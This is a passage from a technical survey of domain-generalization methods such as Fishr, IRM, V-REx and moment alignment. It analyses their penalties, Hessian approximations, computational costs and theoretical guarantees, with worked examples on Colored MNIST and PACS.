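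The penalty grows with the fourth power of the gradients, because the variance is quadratic in the gradients and the penalty is quadratic in the variances. If every gradient doubles, the penalty is 16 times as large. A suitable $\lambda$ therefore depends heavily on the scale of the features and on the stage of training.

### The training algorithm

Ramé and colleagues train the network in repeated steps:

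1. Draw a batch of examples from each training environment, compute the predictions and average the risks.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each single example, but only for the weights of the classifier, the network's last layer.
3. Calculate the variance vector of each environment and add it to a moving average.
4. Once a warm-up period is over, add $\lambda$ times the penalty to the loss.
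5. Update all the weights of the network, including those before the classifier.

The penalty can change the earlier layers because the classifier's gradients depend on the features these layers produce. For a linear classifier with cross-entropy loss, Chen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Moment Alignment*, derive the gradient for class $k$ on one example as

$$(p_k - y_k)\,x,$$

where $x$ is the feature vector, $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 if $k$ is the correct class and 0 otherwise. Everything in this formula is available as soon as the network has made its prediction.

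Fishr leaves out the other layers mainly to save memory. The experiments on natural images use ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 23.5 million weights before the classifier. On PACS, which has seven classes, the classifier has 14,343 weights. With 32 examples from each of three environments, storing one gradient per example takes about 5.5 megabytes for the classifier and 9 gigabytes for the whole network.

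Ramé and colleagues also argue that early layers may need to adapt to differences in style, such as those between photographs and sketches. They couldn't test this with Fishr, so they used IGA on OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects in four styles. IGA reached 56.9% accuracy when it matched the gradient means of all the weights and 67.2% when it matched only the classifier's, compared with 66.4% for ERM. This suggests that restricting the penalty to the classifier can improve accuracy as well as save memory, although gradient variances may behave differently from means.

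As with V-REx, training begins with ERM alone, by default for the first 1,500 of 5,000 steps. The warm-up made little difference in the Fishr paper's tests. It raised average accuracy on Colored MNIST from 58.6% to 59.8% and left it at 67.5% on OfficeHome.

The moving average deals with noise. A variance estimated from a few dozen examples is inaccurate, and because the penalty squares the differences, random errors add to it even when the true variances are equal. Fishr therefore replaces the variance at step $t$ with

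$$\bar v_e^{\,t} = \gamma\,\bar v_e^{\,t-1} + (1-\gamma)\,v_e^{\,t},$$

where $\gamma$ is 0.95 by default. Training treats the old average as a constant, so the current batch affects the penalty only through the last term, which has a factor of $1-\gamma$. To cancel this factor, Ramé and colleagues divide the moving averages by $1-\gamma$ before comparing them, and they state that the strength of the training signal then no longer depends on $\gamma$.

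This isn't quite right for a squared penalty, because the division also enlarges the difference between the environments. If that difference stays steady, the gradient is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as large as it would be without a moving average. The factor is 20 at the default $\gamma$ and ranges from 10 to 100 over the values in their hyperparameter search.

Adding the moving average therefore also strengthens the penalty, which makes it harder to test the value of the averaging itself. When Fishr was tested on the 10% environment of Colored MNIST, the moving average raised accuracy from 34.0% to 58.9% under test-domain validation. Some of this gain may come from the stronger penalty, although searching over $\lambda$ from 10 to 10,000 could partly compensate for the difference. In another Colored MNIST experiment, with batches of 25,000 examples, Fishr worked well without a moving average.

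### A version of V-REx for each feature

The gradient formula also shows what Fishr compares. Take a problem with two classes, in which the classifier computes a weighted sum of the features $z_1, z_2, \ldots$, adds a bias $b$, and turns the total into a probability $\hat y$ that the label $y$ is 1. The gradient on one example is $\hat y - y$ for the bias and $(\hat y - y)\,z_k$ for the weight on feature $k$. Without subtracting the mean, the gradient variances in environment $e$ are

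$$v_e^{b} = \frac{1}{n_e}\sum_i (\hat y_i - y_i)^2, \qquad v_e^{w_k} = \frac{1}{n_e}\sum_i (\hat y_i - y_i)^2\, z_{ik}^2 .$$

The expression for the bias is the mean squared error of the predictions. Matching it across environments is V-REx with squared error in place of cross-entropy. The 85% confident colour model has a mean squared error of 0.1625 in the 80% environment and 0.0925 in the 90% environment, while the shape model has 0.1875 in both.

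Each of the other weights gives a similar comparison, but with each example's squared error multiplied by the square of one feature. Ramé and colleagues therefore describe Fishr as a feature-adaptive version of V-REx. These weighted comparisons can reveal when two environments have the same overall error but the errors fall on different kinds of example.

CORAL, an older method, matches the covariance of the features themselves, without the error term. It compares which features occur in each environment but doesn't use the labels, so it can't detect whether a feature predicts them equally well across environments.

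If a feature is either 0 or 1, Fishr takes the error on the group of examples that have it, multiplies it by the group's share of the environment, and matches the product across environments. Ramé and colleagues describe this as matching the risks on the group. Suppose the squared error is 0.1 wherever a feature is present, but the feature occurs in 20% of examples in one environment and 40% in another. The products are 0.02 and 0.04, so Fishr penalises the model even though its error on the group is the same in both environments. This can easily happen under diversity shift.

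Fishr subtracts the mean before squaring, so it corresponds exactly to V-REx only when the gradient mean of each environment is zero. The difference is often small in practice. For the scale of the colour model, the squared gradient mean is 0.0075, compared with variances of 0.48 and 0.27. In a version of the Colored MNIST experiment that used only classifier gradients, the variants with and without mean subtraction both reached 69.5%.

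Another problem is that the network can reduce the penalty by rescaling its features. If it divides a feature by 10 and multiplies its classifier weight by 10, no prediction changes, but this weight's part of the penalty falls by a factor of 10,000. For the colour model it would fall from 0.011 to about 0.000001, while the bias part would stay at 0.0012 because it depends only on the predictions. Penalties on large weights discourage this rescaling, but only the bias part stops it from removing almost the whole penalty. The bias part is also the closest to V-REx, and shares its weakness when label noise differs between environments.

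### The inconsistency score

Ramé and colleagues give a second justification for Fishr, which starts from a score that the developers of AND-mask proposed. The idea behind the score is that a network may patch together a separate strategy for each environment, and the result may fit all the training data but fail elsewhere. One sign of this would be a change to the weights that hardly affects performance in one environment but greatly harms it in another.

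Let $\theta^*$ be the weights at the end of training. For environment A, let $N_A^{\epsilon}$ be the set of weights that can be reached from $\theta^*$ along a path on which A's risk never moves more than $\epsilon$ from its value at $\theta^*$. The inconsistency score is

$$\mathcal{I}^{\epsilon}(\theta^*) = \max_{A,B}\ \max_{\theta \in N_A^{\epsilon}} \big|R_B(\theta) - R_A(\theta^*)\big| .$$

It is high if weights that are about as good as $\theta^*$ in A have a very different risk in B.

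Proposition 1 splits the score into two parts. It assumes that $\theta^*$ is a minimum of the risk in every training environment, that each risk is a quadratic bowl around it with positive curvature in every direction, and that $\epsilon$ is small. Then, writing $\delta$ for a change in the weights and $H_e$ for the Hessian of environment $e$,

$$\mathcal{I}^{\epsilon}(\theta^*) = \max_{A,B}\Big( R_B(\theta^*) - R_A(\theta^*) + \max_{\frac12\delta^\top H_A\delta \,\le\, \epsilon}\ \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H_B\,\delta \Big).$$

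The first part is the gap between the risks of A and B, which V-REx reduces. The derivation of the AND-mask omits this part by assuming that both risks are zero. The second part is the largest increase in B's risk from a change that raises A's risk by at most $\epsilon$. If the Hessians are diagonal, this increase equals $\epsilon$ times the largest ratio of B's curvature to A's across the weights.

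In the earlier example, a weight has a second derivative of 1 in A and 100 in B. If B's risk is also 0.1 higher at the minimum and $\epsilon = 0.005$, the largest permitted move adds 0.5 to B's risk, so the score is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. With equal curvatures, the score would be only 0.105.

Ramé and colleagues give a shorter version of the argument in their slides. If two environments have the same risk, gradient mean and Hessian at $\theta^*$, the second-order approximations of their risks around $\theta^*$ are identical, so the risks are nearly equal for all weights near $\theta^*$.

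Both versions have limits. The assumption of a shared minimum excludes the colour model, because its gradient means are +0.09 and −0.09 rather than zero. The curvature part of the score shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon$ while the risk gap does not, so for very small $\epsilon$ curvature matters only when the risks are almost equal. The score compares only the training environments, so a low value does not guarantee anything about a new environment.

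Even if gradient variances equal curvatures exactly, Fishr also measures disagreement differently from the score, because the score depends on ratios while Fishr penalises squared differences. A weight with curvatures of 0.01 and 1 has a ratio of 100 and a squared difference of about 1. A weight with curvatures of 100 and 110 has a ratio of 1.1 and a squared difference of 100. Fishr would penalise the second weight far more, although the first one determines the score. Equal Hessians minimise both the ratios and the squared differences, but partly reducing one may do little to reduce the other.

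### From gradient variance to the Hessian

To claim that Fishr aligns Hessians, Ramé and colleagues connect the gradient variance to the Hessian through two other matrices. The empirical Fisher matrix adds up the products of each example's gradient with itself, using the labels in the data. The true Fisher matrix does the same with labels drawn from the model's own predicted probabilities. The diagonals of these matrices, averaged over examples, can be calculated for the scale of the two simple models on Colored MNIST:

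| | Colour model, 80% environment | Colour model, 90% environment | Shape model, either environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient variance | 0.481 | 0.271 | 0.226 |
| Empirical Fisher | 0.489 | 0.278 | 0.226 |
| True Fisher | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.226 |
| Hessian | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.226 |

Treating the gradient variance as the empirical Fisher introduces little error. The two differ by the square of the gradient mean, which is zero at a minimum and small for the colour model.

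The empirical Fisher matrix agrees with the true Fisher matrix when the predicted probabilities match the real label frequencies. This holds for the shape model in both environments, but not for the colour model, which can't match both 80% and 90%. In the 80% environment, the colour model is overconfident and makes more large errors than its probabilities imply, so the empirical value is too high. In the 90% environment, it is too low.

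Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is not fully justified in theory, because it needs strong assumptions, in particular that the predictions converge towards the true label probabilities. They say they accepted weaker guarantees in return for efficiency, and they defend the approximation by citing earlier work which found that the two matrices have a similar structure and differ mainly by a scalar factor. But Fishr also needs that factor to be the same across environments, and here the empirical value is 1.27 times the true one in the first environment and 0.73 times in the second.

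The last step, from true Fisher to Hessian, is exact for a linear classifier on fixed features. For earlier layers, the Hessian has an additional term from the curvature of the network. Ramé and colleagues rely on earlier results that bound the error under mild assumptions.

So the colour model has equal Hessians in the two environments, but its gradient variances differ by a factor of almost 1.8. A method that matched the exact Hessian of this weight would not reject colour. Fishr rejects it only because the gradient variance approximates the Hessian poorly here.

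The Hessian formula explains why. For one example, Chen and colleagues give the Hessian of a softmax classifier as

$$H = \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big) \otimes \big(x\,x^\top\big),$$

where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. The label doesn't appear in it. Two environments can have different classifier Hessians only if their inputs differ, whereas the gradient variance also changes with the relation between input and label. Chen and colleagues treat Fishr as an approximation to exact Hessian matching and describe part of their own method, closed-form moment alignment (CMA), as its exact form. In the colour example the two penalties behave quite differently. CMA also matches gradient means, which do depend on the labels.

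Fishr also approximates the covariance matrix by its diagonal. The full matrix has one entry for each pair of weights. For DomainNet, an image dataset with 345 classes, the classifier has 706,905 weights, so the full matrix would have about 500 billion entries. (The paper prints $5 \times 10^8$, but the square of 706,905 is about $5 \times 10^{11}$.) On Colored MNIST, where the classifier's full matrix fits in memory, accuracy was 69.1% with the full matrix and 69.5% with the diagonal.

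Ramé and colleagues also argue for matching variances throughout training, not only at the end. The true Fisher matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly the network's outputs on different examples respond to changes in the weights. These eigenvalues govern the speed of learning. If they are similar across environments, the network should learn all environments at a similar pace and be less likely to fit one of them early through a shortcut. This argument also depends on the weak step of assuming that the gradient variance follows the true Fisher matrix.

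### The check on Colored MNIST

Ramé and colleagues tested the approximation on a small network trained with ERM on Colored MNIST. In each training environment, they measured the cosine similarity between the vector of gradient variances and the diagonal of the Hessian, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity was above 0.9999 in both environments for the classifier weights. When all the network's weights were included, it was 0.997 in the 90% environment and 0.996 in the 80% environment.

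These figures are high, but cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors. If the gradient variances were 1.27 times the Hessian diagonal in one environment and 0.73 times in the other, the similarity would still be exactly 1 in both. The test shows that weights with high curvature also have high gradient variance, but not that environments with equal gradient variances have equal Hessians, which Fishr needs.

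A second test is more direct. They trained the same network with Fishr on all its weights, keeping the hyperparameters that the developers of IRM had chosen for their own method. The penalty weight rose to about 91,000 after 190 passes through the data. At the end of training, the squared distances between the two training environments were:

| Quantity | ERM | Fishr |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient variances | 1.6 | 0.000041 |
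| Risks | 0.010 | 0.0000038 |
| Hessian diagonals | 0.29 | 0.00027 |

The squared Hessian gap was about 1,000 times smaller with Fishr than with ERM. With Fishr, the gap fell soon after the penalty took effect, whereas with ERM it kept growing. So on this dataset, matching the gradient variances coincided with matching the Hessians.

The cause is less clear. A network that ignores colour should have similar Hessians in both environments, whichever penalty made it do so, because the digit shapes have the same distribution in both. A network that combines colour and shape can have different Hessians, because the colour matches the digit's group in 65% of images in one environment and 70% in the other. The comparison included only ERM and Fishr. Measuring the same gap after training with V-REx would show whether Fishr aligns Hessians more than equalising risks alone does.

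The results also distinguish agreement between environments from flatness, which many researchers associate with good generalisation. The ERM network had small Hessians, so its loss was flat around the final weights, but it relied on colour. The Fishr network's Hessians were larger but matched across environments, and it generalised much better.

### What Fishr costs

Ramé and colleagues present Fishr as adding very little to ERM's memory use and training time. On PACS, they report 0.2% more memory and 2.7% more training time than ERM. On DomainNet, where the classifier is 49 times larger, memory increases by 7.0% and training time by 6.5%. By comparison, they say Fish takes $m$ times as long as ERM with $m$ training environments.

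Chen and colleagues measured a much larger cost. On PACS, Fishr used 14.1 gigabytes where ERM used 6.9, and a training step took 0.68 seconds instead of 0.36. The set-ups differed in several ways:

| | Ramé and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-50 | ViT-S, a small vision transformer |
| Classifier weights on PACS | 14,343 | about 2,700 |
| Examples per environment | 32 | 32 in the accuracy experiments |
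| Graphics processor | Tesla V100 | RTX 6000 in the accuracy experiments |
| Extra memory | 0.2% | 105% |
| Extra time | 2.7% | 87% |

The choice of network doesn't obviously explain the gap. ViT-S passes 384 features to the classifier, while ResNet-50 passes 2,048, so Fishr stores fewer gradients with ViT-S.

Chen and colleagues found that Fishr used only 8.9 megabytes more memory on a dataset with 65 classes than on one with 5. Storing one gradient per example should add this amount, given 60 more classes, 96 examples, 385 weights per class and 4 bytes per number. On PACS, the same calculation gives about 1 megabyte for all the classifier gradients. The remaining 7.3 gigabytes must come from something that hardly depends on the size of the classifier, and the amount is close to the total for ERM. A second copy of the network's intermediate results could account for it. If the code passed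 the data through the network twice, that could also account for the longer training time.

If that is the cause, the extra memory comes from the implementation, not the penalty. Other results in the same comparison also suggest this. Two methods from *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization*, which match gradients and approximate Hessians, used 5.7 gigabytes on PACS, less than ERM, even though they add computation to what ERM does.

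The timings are also less stable than the memory figures, and Chen and colleagues caution that they depend on the state of the hardware during the run. Fishr's extra time ranged from 44% to 87% on four datasets of natural images. CORAL was faster than Fishr on PACS but slower on TerraIncognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs. The small overhead that Ramé and colleagues report is plausible for an efficient implementation, since the classifier gradients take little memory, but anyone who uses different code should measure the overhead themselves.

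## Theory: what the guarantees assume about environments

An invariance penalty compares only the training environments, so it is useful only if agreement among them carries over to unseen environments. Several theorems show that it does, under assumptions about how the environments are related. Arjovsky and colleagues proved one such theorem for IRM with linear models.

### IRM's linear theorem

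In the theorem, a target $Y$ depends linearly on some stable features $Z_1$, plus noise $\epsilon$ that is independent of them:

$$Y = \gamma \cdot Z_1 + \epsilon, \qquad X = S(Z_1, Z_2).$$

The model receives only $X$, a linear mix of the stable features $Z_1$ and other features $Z_2$. The features in $Z_2$ may be correlated with the noise in any way. In the earlier linear example, $Z_1$ is the cause and $Z_2$ is the effect. The theorem also requires that some linear map can recover $Z_1$ from $X$.

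Suppose that $X$ has $d$ dimensions and the representation has rank $r$, so it keeps $r$ independent combinations of the inputs. If there are more than

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training environments and they lie in linear general position, then a representation that elicits an invariant predictor across the training environments also does so across all environments. "All" includes very large changes to the inputs, as long as the average of $Y$ given its causes stays the same and its noise stays within a finite range.

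General position means that the environments differ enough from one another. Formally, for every non-zero vector $x$, the vectors $\mathbb{E}_e[XX^\top]x - \mathbb{E}_e[X\epsilon]$, one for each environment, must span more than $d-r$ dimensions. Each environment then removes one degree of freedom from the set of possible solutions. Two random halves of one dataset would not meet this condition because they have the same distribution. Splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can make the environments differ, but it can also destroy the invariance that IRM is meant to find.

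With 100 input dimensions, a representation of rank 50 needs 53 environments and one of rank 10 needs 101. PACS provides three for training. Arjovsky and colleagues find it encouraging that higher-rank representations need fewer environments, since they also discard less information. But the rank can't be raised freely, because a full-rank representation keeps the spurious features too.

They also call the theorem pessimistic, and their own linear example supports this. For a predictor with weight $v_1$ on the cause and $v_2$ on the effect, the IRMv1 penalty is zero in an environment with noise variance $\sigma^2$ when

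$$\sigma^2\big(v_1^2 + 2v_1v_2 + 2v_2^2 - v_1 - 2v_2\big) + v_2^2 = 0 .$$

If this holds for both $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$, the bracket and $v_2^2$ must both be zero. The only solutions are $(1, 0)$, which uses the cause alone, and $(0, 0)$, which has a higher risk. Two environments are therefore enough, although the theorem requires at least four.

These environments aren't in general position either. For $x = (1, 0)$, every vector in the condition is a multiple of $(1, 0)$, and adding more noise levels doesn't change that. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that such exceptions have measure zero, so environments with randomly chosen covariances would almost never be exceptions. But real environments may differ in only one or two respects, as these do, which makes the result less reassuring than it sounds. The failure is harmless here because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.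 In other problems, having too few environments provably leads to the wrong predictor.

There is no nonlinear version of the theorem. Arjovsky and colleagues considered assuming that each environment removes one degree of freedom from the possible nonlinear representations, but they couldn't define a nonlinear version of general position and prove that it almost always holds. Two environments were often enough in their experiments. They suggest that in those problems no representation can match across two environments unless it has found the causal relationship. Colour on Colored MNIST fits this explanation, because how often it agrees with the label differs between the two training environments. For neural networks in general, the number of environments needed is unknown.

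### The transfer measure and Hessian alignment

Another group of results makes no assumption about causes and instead compares the loss surfaces of the environments. It uses the transfer measure, which Guojun Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021. Fix the features, let $\theta$ be the weights of the classifier, and let $\Gamma$ be a set of classifiers, usually those close to the optimum. Write $R_e^*$ for the lowest risk in environment $e$ that any classifier in $\Gamma$ achieves. The excess risk of a classifier is its risk minus this minimum. The transfer measure from A to B is the largest amount by which the excess risk in B exceeds the excess risk in A:

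$$T_\Gamma(A\,\|\,B) = \sup_{\theta\in\Gamma}\Big[\big(R_B(\theta) - R_B^*\big) - \big(R_A(\theta) - R_A^*\big)\Big].$$

Rearranging the definition gives a bound on the risk in B for every classifier in $\Gamma$:

$$R_B(\theta) \le R_A(\theta) + R_B^* - R_A^* + T_\Gamma(A\,\|\,B).$$

The inconsistency score behind Fishr is similar, but it doesn't subtract each environment's own minimum.

*Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* bounds the transfer measure from one training environment $S$ to a target $T$. It assumes that both risks have the same minimiser and are strongly convex in the classifier, meaning that their curvature is at least some $\mu > 0$ in every direction. If $\Gamma$ contains the classifiers with an excess risk of at most $\delta_S$ in the training environment, strong convexity keeps them within a squared distance of $\delta = 2\delta_S/\mu$ from the minimum.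 A second-order expansion then gives

$$T_\Gamma(S\,\|\,T) \le \tfrac12\,\delta\,\|H_T - H_S\|_2 + o(\delta),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the largest stretch that a matrix applies to any vector of length 1, and $o(\delta)$ is an error that becomes negligible as $\delta$ shrinks.

In the earlier example with curvatures of 1 and 100, let the flatter environment be the training one and set $\delta_S = 0.005$. The transfer measure is then 0.5 − 0.005 = 0.495, exactly the value of the bound. (The theorem as printed has $\delta^2$ in place of $\delta$, because the proof treats a squared distance as a distance. That version would give about 0.005 here, far below the true value.)

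The theorem requires the Hessian of the target, which is unavailable during training. The methods in the same paper match the Hessians of the training environments instead, and the theorem doesn't establish when this substitute is good enough.

### Moment alignment

Chen and colleagues close this gap with the mixture assumption, which states that the target distribution is a weighted average of the training distributions, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The excess risk on such a target is at most the same weighted average of the excess risks in the training environments. The transfer measure from any reference distribution to the target therefore can't exceed the largest transfer measure from that reference distribution to a training environment.

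As their reference, they choose a central distribution $C$, which minimises the largest transfer measure to it from the training environments. The resulting bound is

$$R_T(\theta) \le R_C(\theta) + R_T^* - R_C^* + \tfrac12 \max_{i\ne j} T_\Gamma(i\,\|\,j).$$

The last term depends only on training environments, but the others still matter. $R_C$ is the risk on the central distribution, not the average training risk that the algorithm minimises. The difference $R_T^* - R_C^*$ accounts for targets that are inherently harder, for example because their labels are noisier.

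The factor of one half is doubtful. Its proof assumes a distribution exists halfway between two environments and reverses the direction of the transfer measure that defines $C$. In the example with curvatures 1 and 100, using squared error and allowing the weight to move by 0.1, every distribution that fits the definition of $C$ has a curvature of at most 1. If the target is the steeper environment, the transfer measure from $C$ is at least 0.495, which exceeds the bound of about 0.248. A safe version of the bound uses any one training environment as the reference and omits the factor of one half.

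If an invariant predictor exists, so that one classifier $\theta^*$ is optimal in every training environment, Chen and colleagues obtain

$$T_\Gamma(\mathcal{S}\,\|\,T) \le \tfrac12\,\delta\,\max_{i\neq j}\|H_i - H_j\|_F + o(\delta),$$

where $\mathcal S$ stands for the whole set of training environments, all derivatives are taken at $\theta^*$, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This inequality doesn't need the doubtful half if a training environment serves as the reference. A longer expansion adds differences between third and higher derivatives, which is why they call the theory moment alignment: for a linear classifier, the $n$-th derivative involves the $n$-th moments of the features.

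### When no invariant predictor exists

On most real data, no classifier is optimal in every environment. Chen and colleagues then take $\theta^*$ from the Pareto optimal classifiers, those for which no alternative has a lower risk in every environment. From these they choose the one whose largest gradient across the environments is smallest. Let $G_e$ be the optimality gap, the difference between the risk of $\theta^*$ in environment $e$ and the lowest risk possible there. The bound becomes

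$$T_\Gamma(\mathcal{S}\,\|\,T) \le \tfrac12\max_{i\ne j}\Big(G_j - G_i + \sqrt{\delta}\,\|g_j - g_i\| + \tfrac12\delta\,\|H_j - H_i\|_F\Big) + o(\delta).$$

If no gradient at $\theta^*$ is longer than $g$, the gradient term contributes at most $\sqrt\delta\,g$. Chen and colleagues conclude that methods must make the gradients small as well as similar. This doesn't strictly follow, because the first version of the bound contains only the difference between gradients. But small gradients do help, both by limiting the gradient term and, under strong convexity, by limiting each optimality gap to $g^2/(2\nu)$, where $\nu$ is the smallest curvature.

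Judged by the bound, the colour model on Colored MNIST transfers almost perfectly when the scale of its output is the only weight. At 85% confidence, its optimality gaps in the two training environments are 0.009 and 0.011, its gradients differ by 0.17, and its Hessians are identical. If the scale can move by 0.1, the bound is about 0.01, or 0.02 without the factor of one half.

This is correct for mixtures of the training environments, where the colour model's risk is between 0.34 and 0.51, below the shape model's 0.56. In the test environment, where the link between colour and label is reversed, the colour model's risk is 1.72. The bound doesn't apply there because the test environment is not a mixture of the training environments.

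### The older methods as special cases

Chen and colleagues use the bound to unify several methods. Each reduces at least one of its terms, although some do so only approximately:

| Method | What the penalty reduces | Corresponding term |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | The size of each environment's gradient | Gradient norms |
| IGA | Differences between gradient means | Gradient differences |
| Fish | Negative inner products of gradient means | Gradient differences, when the average gradient is near zero |
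| Fishr | Differences between gradient variances | Hessian differences, if the variances follow the curvature |
| CORAL | Differences between feature means and covariances | Hessian differences, if the predicted probabilities hardly vary |

The link between IRMv1 and IGA comes from an identity:

$$\frac1m\sum_e\|g_e - \bar g\|^2 = \frac1m\sum_e\|g_e\|^2 - \|\bar g\|^2 .$$

The left side is IGA's penalty, and the first term on the right is IRM's, averaged over the environments. ERM drives the average gradient $\bar g$ towards zero, where the two penalties agree. For the colour model, both equal 0.0075. Fish's inner products reduce to the same quantity when $\bar g$ is zero.

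CORAL is related to Hessian matching because the classifier's Hessian is an average of products of features, weighted by a factor that depends on the predicted probabilities. If that factor were the same for every example, matching the means and covariances of the features would match the Hessians exactly. In practice the factor varies with the features, so two environments can have equal covariances but different Hessians.

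Fishr fits less well, since it penalises the colour model even though that model's Hessians are equal across environments. V-REx isn't one of Chen and colleagues' special cases, because their transfer measure subtracts each environment's minimum risk before comparing environments. V-REx is closer to a variant in their appendix that compares the risks directly.

One argument is that the theory explains why methods that match both gradients and Hessians do better than those that match only one. This argument is not a proof, because reducing one term of an upper bound on the target risk need not reduce the risk itself, and a penalty can increase the training risk, which also appears in the bound.

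### Convexity and the neighbourhood of the optimum

Cross-entropy with a linear classifier is convex but not strongly convex. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class leaves all predictions unchanged, so the curvature in that direction is zero. Chen and colleagues point out that an L2 penalty, which penalises large weights, supplies the missing curvature. But if that curvature is only 0.0001, an excess risk of 0.01 gives $\delta = 2 \times 0.01/0.0001 = 200$. Classifiers up to $\sqrt{200} \approx 14$ units away then count as near the optimum, and a second-order expansion may be useless at that distance.

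The theorems also treat the features as fixed, while training changes them. The rescaling of features that lowers Fishr's penalty without changing any prediction also lowers a penalty on the squared Hessian difference. But if the curvature comes from the loss and not from an L2 penalty, the smallest curvature $\nu$ shrinks in proportion to the Hessians, so $\delta$ grows and the Hessian term of the bound stays the same. A smaller penalty during training therefore doesn't always mean a smaller bound.

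Finally, the bounds concern true risks, not averages over a finite sample, so matching derivatives on memorised training examples doesn't make them small.

### Targets inside and outside the mixtures

Chen and colleagues say that the mixture assumption generally holds. For Gaussian training distributions, they cite the result that mixtures of enough Gaussians can approximate any smooth distribution. But that result relies on choosing the Gaussians freely, and the training environments are few and already given. For example, a mixture of Gaussians with means 0 and 1 cannot have a mean of 3. In their discussion of limitations, they accept that the assumption may fail or be impossible to verify.

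If the test environment is assumed to be a mixture of the training environments, it can't contain any kind of input that is missing from all of them. The assumption therefore rules out diversity shift, such as testing on sketches after training on photographs, art and cartoons. It also rules out the reversed correlation between colour and label in Colored MNIST.

Chen and colleagues cite *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* as earlier work with a similar assumption, but MM-REx uses negative weights to cover targets outside the mixtures. IRM also aims to generalise to such targets. In the linear example, minimising the worst training risk gives a predictor that works well for noise variances between 10 and 20, while IRM's predictor works for every variance. The moment-alignment bounds avoid IRM's linear model of the data and its need for many environments, but they don't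 cover targets outside the mixtures.

When the target is a mixture of the training environments, the simpler guarantee behind group DRO already applies, which is that any fixed model's target risk can't exceed its risk on its worst training environment. No bound that holds for every mixture can be lower, since the target might be that environment.

The same point applies to the Hessian bound for a shared optimum. Chen and colleagues' set $\Gamma$ contains only classifiers with an excess risk of at most $\delta_S$ in every training environment, so their excess risk on any mixture is also at most $\delta_S$, whatever the Hessians are. The Hessian term equals $\delta_S\,\|H_i - H_j\|_F/\nu$, which is smaller than $\delta_S$ only if the Hessians differ by less than the smallest curvature, $\nu$. With curvatures of 1 and 100 and $\delta_S = 0.005$, the simple bound is 0.005 and the Hessian bound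 is 0.495. Matching derivatives can make small errors in the classifier raise the risk by about the same amount in each environment, but the bound for mixtures already follows from the training risks.

Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, also use mixtures as their reference but allow the target to lie outside them. For any mixture weights $\pi_i$, they prove

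$$R_T(\theta) \le \sum_i \pi_i R_i(\theta) + L\,W_1\Big(T, \sum_i \pi_i D_i\Big),$$

where $D_i$ is the distribution of training environment $i$ and $L$ limits how fast the loss can change as the features change. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the target is a mixture, the right weights make the distance zero and leave a weighted average of the training risks.

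Their related bound compares the features separately for each label and can distinguish colour from shape. If the model's only feature is its score in log-odds, turning 85% agreement into 10% for the colour model means moving three quarters of the examples a distance of 3.47, so the bound is 0.42 + 2.60 = 3.02. For the shape model, the distance is zero and the bound equals its actual risk of 0.56. But calculating these distances requires data from the test environment.

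To get a bound they can train on, Yeom and colleagues replace the distance with the sum of an alignment loss, the scatter of the training features and the diameter of the feature space. No two distributions in a space can be further apart than its diameter, so the inequality would hold without the other two terms. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect that reducing the alignment loss will reduce the target risk.

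## Theory: proofs and examples of failure

The positive bounds all assume something about how the test environment relates to the training environments. Several negative results show that a model can still rely on spurious features when a penalty is zero or tiny. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved two such results for IRM, one for linear and one for nonlinear models.

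In their data model, the label $y$ is 1 with probability $\eta$ and −1 otherwise. Each input $x$ mixes two groups of features, both with Gaussian noise:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_s \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I), \qquad x = f(z_c, z_s).$$

Given the label, the stable features $z_c$ have the same distribution in every environment. The $d_s$ spurious features $z_s$ have a mean $\mu_e$ and a variance $\sigma_e^2$ that depend on the environment $e$. The mixing function $f$ can be any function that maps different features to different inputs. Each of the $m$ training environments has unlimited data, so any failure comes from the objective, not sampling error. IRM succeeds if it finds the optimal invariant predictor, which makes the best possible use of $z_c$ and ignores $z_s$.

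### Too few environments in linear models

In the linear case, both $f$ and the representation are linear. If $m > d_s$, then outside degenerate cases every representation that meets IRM's condition with a non-zero classifier ignores the spurious features. If $m \le d_s$ and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some representation that uses spurious features also meets the condition exactly and has lower risk than the optimal invariant predictor, so the minimum of the IRM objective relies on spurious features.

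For example, suppose there are one stable feature with mean $y$ and two spurious features, all with variance 1, and the two labels are equally common. The spurious features have means $2y$ and 0 in environment A, and 0 and $2y$ in environment B. Each spurious feature is informative in only one environment, but their sum has mean $2y$ and variance 2 in both, so the best classifier on the sum is the same in A and B. The stable feature alone gives 84% accuracy, the sum alone 92%, and the two together 96%. In a new environment where the spurious features have means $-2y$ and 0, the combined predictor's accuracy falls to 28%, while the stable feature still gives 84%.

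A third training environment with means $y$ and 0 would show that the sum's mean varies, because it would be $y$ there instead of $2y$. If both means were $y$ in the third environment, the sum would again have mean $2y$, so the variation would go undetected. The theorem excludes this and other degenerate cases.

With 10 stable and 90 spurious dimensions, the theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues requires 101 environments, while the one by Rosenfeld and colleagues requires 91. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that 90 are not enough. The earlier theorem does not cover the case where its condition fails. Under Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, the three training environments in PACS could rule out at most two spurious dimensions.

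A second theorem describes predictors that use only spurious features and still make fewer training errors than the optimal invariant predictor. This is a more serious failure than a small reliance on spurious features, which might do little harm. The sum in the example is one such predictor. In simulations with unit variances, such predictors existed until the number of environments came close to the number of spurious dimensions minus the number of stable ones.

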